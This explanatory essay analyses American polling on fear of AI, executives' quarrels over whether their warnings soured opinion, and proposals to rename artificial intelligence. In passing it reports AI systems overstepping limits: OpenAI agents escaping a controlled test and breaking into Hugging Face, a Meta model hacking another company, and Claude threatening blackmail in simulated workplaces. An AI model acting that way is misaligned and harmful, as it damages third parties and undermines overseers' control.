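# The public image of AI safety, and whether rebranding the field reduces fear of AI

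## What is the public-image problem of AI safety?

AI safety is research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for work on preventing catastrophe. Much of the technical work is called *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Two concerns come up constantly. *Loss of control*, which newspapers call AI running amok, is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. These are different dangers, though people often talk about them as one. AI systems could escape human control and do limited damage, and people could do catastrophic damage with systems that obey them.

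AI safety has an image problem because much of the American public is wary of AI, and some people in the industry and in the safety field think their own talk of danger is part of the reason. They propose renaming the field, emphasizing other parts of it, or reassuring the public. Whether any of this could work depends on whose image is bad and what people are afraid of.

### The technology, the companies and the safety field

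Commentary on "AI's image" often doesn't distinguish between the technology, the companies that build it, and the people who try to make it safe. For example, Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, blamed the industry's storytelling for a Pew Research Center poll result, but Pew's question was about the use of AI in daily life and did not mention the industry.

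Pollsters sometimes ask about the AI companies themselves, and respondents mostly view them unfavourably. In a Cook Political Report poll of 37 swing districts, voters viewed AI companies unfavourably by two to one, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*. CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May 2026 why the companies encourage people to use AI. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities named the companies' own power and the replacement of human workers as top motives, while smaller majorities credited them with wanting medical advances or easier tasks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans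 say AI firms not doing enough*.

Many people use AI despite its poor public image. NBC News (2026) found that 56% of registered voters had used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or a similar tool in the previous two or three months.

The safety field's own image is harder to measure, because the national polls discussed here cover AI, its makers and the government, but not safety researchers. Commentators make three complaints: that safety people are *doomers*, a usually dismissive label for those who think AI catastrophe likely; that they are a niche group with a niche worry; and that talk of danger is a sales tactic. On a call reported by the news site Axios, Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described company leaders' warnings as "part fundraising" and partly a way of "justifying their existence". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* also cites a consultant, Paul Keary, who relayed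 some executives' view that the warnings reflect genuine concern. Dowling was talking about chief executives, but the suspicion easily extends to researchers, since many of them are paid by the same firms. Renaming the research would do little to answer this suspicion, because it is about motive.

### How opinion has moved

The most quoted figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (18 August 2026): 52% of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI's growing place in everyday life, up from 37% in 2021. The increase was not steady, according to the yearly values in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

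| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Fourteen points of the fifteen-point rise in concern came between mid-December 2022 and the start of August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only weeks before the December survey. Since August 2023 the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, and the latest wave, with 3,488 respondents, has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The 2021 question was worded differently (it used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples), so the first row is not strictly comparable with the rest. This hardly matters here, because the December 2022 survey used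 the present wording and produced almost the same result. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the "equally concerned and excited" group shrank by ten points and the enthusiasts by five, so much of the shift looks like ambivalent people becoming more concerned than excited.

The total is flat, but Pew Research Center notes that concern has kept rising among adults under 30, reaching a majority (55%) for the first time in 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, the rise came mainly in the first two years.

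The plateau fits poorly with Tangermann's interpretation of these numbers, which is that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it. The trend tables of Quinnipiac University (2026) fit it even less well. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time barely changed, going from 22% to 21%.

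The same tables show that some attitudes did worsen over that year. In March 2026, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day life, and 34% expected more good than harm. Eleven months earlier, in April 2025, the figures were 44% and 38%. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint dated the 44% to October, which would make the rise much faster, but April is the pollster's own date. The rise came partly from people making up their minds, as the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults on 19–23 March.

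Question wording, including the answers offered, explains much of the difference between polls. NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters, between 27 February and 3 March 2026, to rate their feelings towards "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence". 26% were positive, 27% neutral and 46% negative. Seven weeks later, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported 43% favourable and 54% unfavourable among 1,001 registered voters. Positive feeling towards AI is unlikely to have risen seventeen points in that time. The Fox figures add up to 97%, so most people who would have answered "neutral" to NBC had to pick a side. Pew and the swing-district poll differ for a similar reason. In the swing districts 31% were more excited than concerned, against Pew's 9%, but Pew offered an "equally" option that more than a third of respondents chose.

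In the NBC poll, 57% of voters said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and 34% said the reverse. This result deserves more attention than the one commentators emphasized, that AI was less popular than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Fewer voters felt positive about AI than about ICE (26% against 38%), but fewer also felt negative about it (46% against 56%). AI's net rating was slightly lower (minus 20 against minus 18), a difference smaller than the poll's 3.1-point margin of error.

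The autumn polls are no more favorable to AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 39% said AI has a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, though three points is roughly the sampling error of a poll that size. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. The same respondents split almost evenly on whether AI is good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally.

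### What people are afraid of

The October poll is the most useful for ranking fears because respondents rated several dangers on the same scale. The shares who saw a "high risk" were 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the elimination of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality, and 33% for human extinction. Extinction ranked well below the other dangers, but about as many people saw a high risk of it as saw a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier (34%).

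Job loss is among the public's top worries about AI wherever pollsters ask. In a June 2026 Pew poll, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In a Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% a year before. Worry about deception ranks at least as high. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 77% worried about AI stirring up political chaos, compared with 71% who worried about permanent job losses (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025).

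In most comparisons, loss of control ranks below these concerns but above extinction. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports on a survey of 1,004 registered voters conducted between 28 February and 2 March 2026. It found that 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, while 80% were that concerned about AI eroding trust in what they see and hear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using AI to harm others.

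Control ranks higher among people's concerns when they are asked what the government should do. About eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. I don't think this shows that eight in ten fear a machine revolt, because few people would call human control unimportant, and people can want a safeguard without expecting the harm it is meant to prevent.

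More people oppose data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, than hold any of the fears about control. In the October poll, 66% opposed new ones in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons in March, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes hostility to data centres and fear of extinction as separate channels of opposition to the same thing, and the reasons people give support this. A campaign that persuaded everyone that AI will stay under control would not address concerns about electricity costs.

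### Worry, perceived risk, trust and support for regulation

"Fear of AI" can mean several things that pollsters have to measure separately. *Perceived risk* is how likely or how bad people think a harm is. *Worry* is how much it preoccupies them. *Trust* is confidence in a particular person or thing, such as a chatbot's answers, a company or a regulator. *Support for regulation* is a view about policy.

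The clearest evidence that people can want AI regulated without worrying much about it comes from an April 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), which surveyed 2,444 US adults online and weighted the answers to match the population. YouGov had asked how "concerned" people were that AI might end the human race. Respondents could take this as a question about how likely that outcome was, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they felt, so Rethink Priorities asked about probability and daily worry separately. Some 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, while 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. At least 42% of adults were therefore hardly worried and still wanted regulation, just as most people favour food inspection without worrying much about their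 food.

Worry was also more closely correlated with a general expectation of harm than with a belief in extinction, and neither worry nor belief in extinction was robustly associated with support for regulation after the analysts accounted for other attitudes. These correlations come from a single poll that is three years old, and opinion has moved since. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about assuming that support for regulation automatically rises and falls with worry.

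The measures also changed at different rates. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac found that the share expecting job losses rose fourteen points and the share expecting harm in daily life rose eleven. The share who think the government does too little to regulate AI rose five points, from 69% to 74%, and trust in AI's answers barely changed. Many Americans evidently want more regulation but doubt that the government can do it well. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 63% of registered voters in January doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a view largely unchanged since 2023.

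People also see AI as a bigger threat to jobs in general than to their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete.

Poll results vary most on questions about extinction. In 2023, YouGov set no time limit and found that 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Around the same time, Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises, 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Some of the difference between the 9% and this combined 63% may be a real rise in fear, but "moderate risk" and "moderately likely"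 are different thresholds, and only the earlier question had a ten-year limit.

Some of these answers may not express settled beliefs. A Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, reported in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), found that 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans cannot control it, while 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% therefore gave both answers. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but they are in tension. Rethink Priorities had already warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject can collect pseudo-opinions, which are answers people make up on the spot.

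### What a message can change, and to what end

Someone who wants to change any of these attitudes through communication alone can use rebranding, framing or reassurance. *Rebranding* means changing the name or public identity of a thing without necessarily changing the thing. *Framing* is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress and in which words. For example, an advocate can talk about fraud and jobs, or about extinction, and be truthful either way. *Reassurance* is communication meant to lower people's sense of risk, such as a company's statement that its model has passed its tests. Critics call it *safetywashing* when companies or researchers present work as safer than it is, or as safety work when it does little to reduce risk.

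Polls like those above cannot show how a change of message would affect public opinion, because too much else happens between one poll and the next. Testing that requires a *survey experiment*, in which researchers show different texts to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers.

People who want a better image for AI safety disagree about whether the public should be less afraid of AI, and an experiment showing that a message lowers fear cannot settle that question. Many companies want less fear. Several chief executives told Axios privately that they were nervous about a "ban AI" movement by 2028, and according to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint, local resistance to data centres could slow the industry's growth. Many safety advocates want the public to press for regulation or slower development. They need people to take the danger seriously, because a public that felt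 entirely reassured would have little reason to act. Many people already favour a slower pace. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, some 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, though CBS News found very few who wanted to stop it altogether.

Both aims concern changing how much people fear AI, regardless of how much fear is warranted. A third standard is whether people's fear matches the risk. By this standard, a message is harmful if it calms people who had judged a real danger about right, or if it makes people more afraid than the evidence supports.

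It is hard to judge whether public fear of AI matches the risk, because people disagree about the size of the largest risk. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, while President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Polls cannot settle this, and Talking Points Memo is right to warn against taking majority opinion here as "a good proxy for reality". The comparison is easier to make one hazard at a time. The fear of hacking, which tops the October list, has a solid basis, since OpenAI disclosed over the summer that its agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. The evidence on jobs is more mixed. While 71% expect losses over twenty years, Reuters wrote in September that the extent of disruption in the labour market remains to be seen. A message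 that left people calmer about hacking and less certain about jobs would leave them better informed, even though it might not improve AI's overall favourability.

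## Did warnings from AI leaders turn the public against AI?

Some of the most powerful people in AI blame the technology's bad reputation on what others in the industry have said about it. This became an open dispute in 2026, mostly among people with a financial or policy stake. The dates of the polls offer some support for the accusation when it comes to fears about jobs, but little for other concerns.

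### The accusers and their interests

David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, said that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". He was speaking on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. Axios linked his complaint to a run of recent remarks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had said he could not rule out that his company's AI model, Claude, is conscious. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, had said that AI would weaken the economic and political power of highly educated voters, many of them women and most of them Democrats. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had predicted that people would one day pay for AI as they pay for a utility. Altman's prediction is unappealing when bills are high, but it is hardly a warning of danger. Sacks has a policy interest in making this complaint, since he opposes a federal regulator for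 AI and accuses Amodei of using fear to get strict rules.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that "very well-respected people" had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative", though TechSpot reported that he conceded neither optimists nor pessimists can be dismissed entirely. He also claimed that 90% of the messaging was about pessimism and the end of the world, and that it was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). In May he called it "ridiculous" to tell people that AI threatens humanity's existence or will eliminate half of entry-level jobs. His reason, according to Ma (2026) in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, was that graduates who believe such forecasts may avoid software engineering, and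 the country may then run short of engineers. Nvidia sells chips to the AI industry, so it loses money if fear holds back investment in AI.

On *All-In* in August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei specifically of fuelling the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Baker feared for AI companies' business and for American leadership in the technology, and wanted Amodei to present a more positive image. Technology investors stand to gain if opposition to data centres fades.

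Altman has faced the accusation himself and has also made it against Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security weaknesses to release publicly. Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and compared Anthropic to a firm that builds a bomb and then sells shelters. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate but said that doom-laden talk had not helped. OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic and, as Fast Company pointed out, soon restricted access to a new security tool of its own.

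Chris Lehane, whose job as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer is to win public and political support for the company, was less specific. In the same month, after an attack on Altman's home, he said some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports that he criticized both people who promise a life of leisure in beachside homes and "doomers". He wanted the industry to explain why AI will be good for people and their families.

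In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He was surprised that talk among AI developers was "so filled with doom", and he did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He sees concentrated power as the main danger and proposes giving everyone a "personal superintelligence", a superhuman AI system that works for its user, which Meta is building. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that the essay came days after one of Meta's models hacked another company.

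The accusers make different claims. Huang is mostly worried about investment and careers. Zuckerberg questions whether the people issuing the warnings are consistent, and he could be right even if nobody outside the industry had heard them. Polls can test only Sacks and Baker's claim that the warnings made the public view AI more negatively.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 15 August in a long post on X. He agreed that AI is unpopular and that this is serious, but he did not think that warnings from him or other leaders were the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in the post's central passage, which Willison (2026) reproduces. He wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and always suspect them of finding some new way to take advantage. In his view, the causes of this distrust go back decades and AI is only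 the latest case.

Some people urged Anthropic to run a "glitzy marketing campaign". Amodei thought this would fail because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. In his view, the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises.

In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) reports that Amodei said his essays present risks and benefits equally, and that people who post clips on social media make him sound gloomier than he is. He said Anthropic would do more in biology and medicine, avoid making empty promises before it had results, and talk honestly about risks in the meantime. He considered honesty right in itself and no worse for public credibility than ignoring risks that people "instinctively understand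 are real".

Amodei's long essays support the claim that he presents both the benefits and the risks of AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) was optimistic, while *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) asked whether society is mature enough for the power it is about to receive. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that Anthropic had often described AI's benefits better than some self-described optimists had. But far more people see a headline than read a long essay, and his best-known forecast, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, is alarming even in full context.

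Amodei has also previously accepted that leaders' words affect how the public sees AI. Sherwood News reported that in the 2024 essay he worried that his peers had tainted public perception with grandiose claims and "sci-fi baggage". His 2026 post is consistent with this, because in it he denies only that warnings are the *primary* cause.

The "crisis of trust" goes back decades, so it cannot by itself explain why concern about AI jumped in the first half of 2023. It could explain why people viewed the technology negatively once they noticed it, and the widespread suspicion of AI companies' motives fits this. But fear of AI may also have reduced trust in the companies, and Amodei gives no reason in his post to rule that out.

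There is also little evidence yet that people would warm to AI once it delivered benefits. Pew's measure of concern hardly changed between the surveys before and after Google DeepMind researchers won a 2024 Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein structures. This is a weak test, because a protein structure is many steps away from a treatment that patients receive. Zuckerberg says that communities are more supportive where developers invest for the long term, but he gives no figures for that support. His example is Richland Parish, Louisiana, where teachers received $50,000 bonuses after Meta's data centre raised tax revenue.

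### Danger as a sales pitch

Other critics think the warnings were a form of marketing. They reason that a product that could transform or destroy society must be very powerful, and that investors will pay for a powerful product. According to Il Post's *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene*, the more disruptive AI seemed, the easier it was to justify the billions spent on it. Axios adds that portraying AI as dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. Amodei has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong guardrails before less careful competitors do, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026.

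The technology writer Om Malik makes a subtler version of the argument in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026). A *mythos*, in the Greek sense, is a story that people accept without verifying it, and he thinks Anthropic chose the name Mythos to encourage people to accept its claims the same way. The name is weak evidence of that intent. He is more convincing when he argues that outsiders need to see safety evaluations before they believe a company's account of its own product, whether that account is frightening or comforting.

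Altman's complaint about Anthropic applies to him too. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* notes that he has spoken repeatedly about existential risk, signed a letter about human extinction and urged Congress to regulate AI.

Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", by which he means frightening the government into adopting rules that Anthropic can easily comply with and smaller rivals cannot. Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Such exemptions would answer the charge for start-ups, but they would not help a rival as large as Meta.

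The warnings may still be sincere, since people can profit from saying what they believe. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit, years before it sold a chatbot, because they thought the technology too risky to leave to the profit motive. Motive also matters less to the causal question than the critics suggest, because a warning can frighten people whether or not the speaker means it. Listeners who take it for a sales tactic may discount the danger and trust the company less, which would hurt the industry's image without making them more afraid of AI.

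### The softer tone of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of populist policy proposals, including a four-day working week and a public wealth fund that would invest in AI and pay citizens. It had recently bought TBPN, a podcast known for its enthusiasm about technology, and put it under Lehane. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, which advocates AI regulation, told the Wall Street Journal that public scepticism had made it untenable for companies to oppose every rule, and that their next best move was to put themselves "in the driver's seat".

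Job forecasts softened over the following weeks. In 2023 Altman had said that jobs would certainly disappear. Il Post reports that he now said he was glad to have been wrong about how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level work. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, had predicted in February that AI would fully automate the office work of lawyers, accountants and marketers within 12 to 18 months. He later said he had meant individual tasks, not whole professions. This was less of a retreat than it looks, since Angelo had already described the forecast in April as being about "most tasks". By August Amodei, too, was calling AI a multiplier of output.

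One likely reason Altman changed his mind is commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI expected its annual revenue to grow from $25 billion to $280 billion by 2030. A company in that position needs customers who are not afraid of it. But Altman also had good grounds for changing his mind, because the earlier forecasts went further than the evidence supported. Angelo cites a February study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, in which the vast majority of 6,000 executives saw little effect of AI on their operations, and US unemployment had dipped to 4.3% in March.

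The softening was mostly in warnings about jobs. OpenAI still said in August that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. Investors also still liked to hear that AI could replace workers. Shares in the technology companies Block and Cloudflare rose after they announced job cuts that they attributed to AI.

Some companies also spent money to improve their image, but the known spending provides little evidence about whether this works. AI companies advertised heavily at the 2026 Super Bowl, but a Fast Company columnist thought much of the advertising was too vague to be memorable, though without audience figures to support this. Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026 through political committees that oppose state regulation of AI, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. That money is meant to influence who makes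 the laws, so even repeated election wins would not show that voters had become less afraid of AI.

### Comparing the dates

If warnings from AI leaders drove public opinion, concern should have risen when the warnings intensified and fallen when they softened. The table lists the main polls alongside what leaders were saying and other events at the time.

| Surveys compared | Change in opinion | What AI leaders were saying | Other events |
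|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, December 2022 and August 2023 | Sharp rise in concern | First prominent warnings about misuse and extinction | ChatGPT's first months |
| Pew, August 2023 and June 2026 | Almost none | Repeated warnings about jobs and catastrophe, then softer job forecasts | Layoffs, data-centre disputes |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 and March 2026 | More people expect job losses and personal harm | Amodei's and Suleyman's job forecasts | Layoffs, data-centre disputes |
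| Reuters/Ipsos, August and September 2026 | Little or none | Zuckerberg's essay, Amodei's post | Aftermath of the summer's hacking incidents |

The jump in 2023 appears to fit the accusation best, but the polls don't distinguish the effect of the warnings from the effect of chatbots becoming widely used. In March, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that described how people might misuse it to make bombs or dangerous chemicals. Soon afterwards, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the letter that compared the risk from AI to nuclear war. During the same months, millions of people used a capable chatbot for the first time.

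The theory that chief executives' recent remarks turned the public against AI fits the next three years badly. Amodei made his forecast about entry-level jobs in May 2025, and Pew's survey the following month found no increase in concern. By June 2026, he had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Suleyman had made his prediction and Anthropic had withheld Mythos, but overall concern was still at its August 2023 level. The measure may have been near its ceiling among people open to persuasion, but there was no recent change in concern for the remarks to explain.

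Jobs are the exception. The share of people expecting job losses rose sharply between Quinnipiac's first and second surveys. Amodei's forecast came just after the first, and Suleyman's came just before the second. Since unemployment remained low, most people who expected job losses can't have been generalizing from losing their own jobs. Forecasts from famous executives are an obvious possible source of that expectation.

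Employers cited AI in 22% of the US layoffs recorded in 2026, according to Il Post. Some of those explanations may be excuses. Jack Dorsey, the founder of Block, halved its staff in February and later admitted that the company had hired too many people in earlier years. Such explanations may worry readers whether or not they are true. They also make it hard to separate the effect of leaders' words from that of real events, because a layoff notice that blames AI is both.

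Warnings from AI leaders explain much less of the opposition to data centres, which is mostly about local costs such as electricity bills. The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* indicates how far the opposition had spread by June 2026. Even the hosts of *All-In* look beyond Amodei for an explanation. In a later August episode, according to a summary by Shortform (2026), they discussed data centres as symbols of wealth extraction by an elite, which is close to Amodei's own diagnosis of distrust.

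Wilkins (2026) argues in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* that executives mistake people's anger about what AI and data centres are doing to their lives for a problem of messaging and trust. He is unfair to Amodei, who rejected the idea of a marketing fix. The polls do support him on data centres, where residents are objecting to something they can see and hear.

The softer tone has not visibly improved public opinion either, but its effect is hard to judge so far. It began only in spring 2026, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training in response. The softer tone might have helped a little while these incidents did more harm.

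### What data could isolate the effect of leaders' words

Even with more careful dating, the existing polls could not show how much the warnings mattered, because they do not record who heard which warning. Many warnings also arrive with the thing they warn about. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the public learned both that the company was worried and that a more capable hacking tool existed. Public opinion also affects what companies say. They softened their message partly because opinion was bad, so a simple comparison could make reassurance look harmful even if it wasn't.

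Comparisons between countries have similar problems. Axios cites a 2025 Stanford report in which more than 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans. Americans hear more from American chief executives, but the two countries also differ in their media, politics and experience of technology companies.

A better test would be a panel survey, in which researchers interview the same people several times and ask which statements they have heard. The list would include a few invented statements to identify people who claim to have heard things they haven't. If concern rose more among people who had heard a warning than among similar people who hadn't, that would support the claim that warnings turned the public against AI. It wouldn't prove it, because people who are already worried may pay more attention to warnings.

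Daily polling around a single unexpected statement would reduce that problem. An essay such as *The Adolescence of Technology* would be a better subject than the Mythos announcement because it contained a warning without a new product. Researchers could also count how often leaders warn about jobs, misuse or extinction, and check whether each fear rises after warnings about it. The count would also replace Huang's "90% of the messaging" with a measured figure.

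AI companies could run the most informative test. A company could choose cities at random, run a positive campaign in half of them, and survey all of them before, during and some months after it. Differences between the two groups would show the campaign's effect, because national news about layoffs or hacking would reach both. The experiment would also directly test Amodei's prediction that marketing won't restore trust, and it would cost a small fraction of what the industry is spending on data centres.

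## Would another name for artificial intelligence make it less frightening?

In *AI's PR Problem* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2017), Jerry Kaplan blamed the public's fear of AI on its name. Kaplan taught the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford University. If he was right, the term "artificial intelligence" would alarm people whatever companies said about the technology. Researchers have since tested parts of his argument and found that the choice of term changes how people imagine and judge a computer system, but there is little evidence so far that it changes how much they fear losing control of one.

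### Kaplan's argument

Researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s for efforts to make computers solve problems that had required human intelligence. Kaplan thought that people had come to see the machines as "proto-humans". Anyone who sees them that way will expect them to develop ambitions and grudges, and eventually to rebel like the robot hosts in the television series *Westworld*. In Kaplan's view this fear is mistaken, because machines have no ambitions, and a duller name would make the mistake less likely. With a less "spooky" name, he wrote, AI might seem as prosaic as operations research, a branch of applied mathematics that few people fear.

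Kaplan suggested the name "anthropic computing" instead, before the AI company Anthropic existed. "Anthropic" comes from the Greek word for a human being, and he wanted the term to cover machines that mimic human form or abilities, so it keeps the comparison he was trying to get rid of.

Kaplan blamed the name, but he also blamed the lack of a coherent theory of AI, which left outsiders unable to judge progress and gave the loudest voices the most attention. His argument about the name addresses only the fear of machines as proto-humans. He pointed out that Jacquard looms took over the work of expert needleworkers in the nineteenth century without wanting better jobs for themselves, but a needleworker could still reasonably fear losing work to the loom.

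### Were the machines getting smarter?

Kaplan also said that the stream of news about computers beating people at one task after another did not mean that the tools were growing smarter. The Google program that had recently won a Go contest was not an improved version of the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In a car, the feature that warned of drifting out of lane worked quite differently from the one that planned the route. He saw these as unrelated techniques, with no sign that they were adding up to a general intelligence.

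This description was reasonable in 2017 but is now out of date. General-purpose chatbots now use a single model for many jobs that used to need separate programs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, and two of the articles they gave readers illustrate the change. One was OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1-preview. The company claimed that the same model had improved in science, coding and mathematics, and that it performed comparably to PhD students on hard tests. The other was Anthropic's 2025 account of simulated workplaces in which Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Models from other companies behaved in similar ways.

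The blackmail result bears on Kaplan's reassurance that machines are "just doing what we built them to do". His example was a self-driving car, which would never sign up with Uber to earn petrol money during its owner's meeting unless the owner told it to. Nobody has shown that today's systems are sentient, so he may still be right that there is "no 'they'". But a system doesn't need feelings or human ambitions to do something its makers didn't want, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

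Some of the fear is a response to what AI systems can do and have done, which weakens the case for a new name. The timing also weakens it, since polls showed concern jumping in 2023, more than sixty years after the field got its name.

### Other names, mostly meant to deflate hype

Most of the other proposed names come from people with a different complaint, that "artificial intelligence" makes the technology sound too impressive. The philosopher David Gunkel has collected several of them. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang recommends "applied statistics" because it is less "sexy". Stefano Quintarelli coined SALAMI, short for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences, to avoid what he called the "implicit bias" in the usual name. The linguist Emily Bender has encouraged people to use it.

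Gunkel objects that both names describe machine learning and don't fit older systems, which follow rules that programmers wrote. He would rather go back to "cybernetics", which the mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced in 1948 for the science of communication and control in animals and machines. Its standard example is a thermostat, which controls temperature without raising the question of whether it understands heat. John McCarthy, who proposed "artificial intelligence" for a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, later explained that he had wanted to "escape association with cybernetics" and to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He did not give fear of machines as a reason. The name also helped to win funding for the meeting.

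Some critics argue that the name both frightens people and exaggerates what the systems can do. IE University's *Why the Term ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Is Misleading*, for example, calls the name vague and lists "AI anxiety" among its effects. But reducing hype can conflict with calming people. Kaplan wanted the public to accept AI as a set of "potent tools", while someone who worries about hype may want people to trust those tools less. A name that makes a system sound more ordinary could easily make people more willing to let it make decisions about them.

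### What people think the words refer to

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the earliest of the tests described here, in a survey of 2,000 Americans that the research organisation GovAI published in 2019. They randomly gave each respondent one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten applications used that technology. For every application except social robots, the share of people who picked it depended on the term. The differences were largest for industrial robots, followed by Google Search. On average, people who saw "automation" picked about one more application than people who saw "AI", and those who saw "robotics" picked about half an application fewer.

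This was a test of meaning, so it did not directly measure fear. But it raises a difficulty with renaming AI, because a new term may bring different machines to mind, and if people feel calmer about "automation", they may be thinking of a factory.

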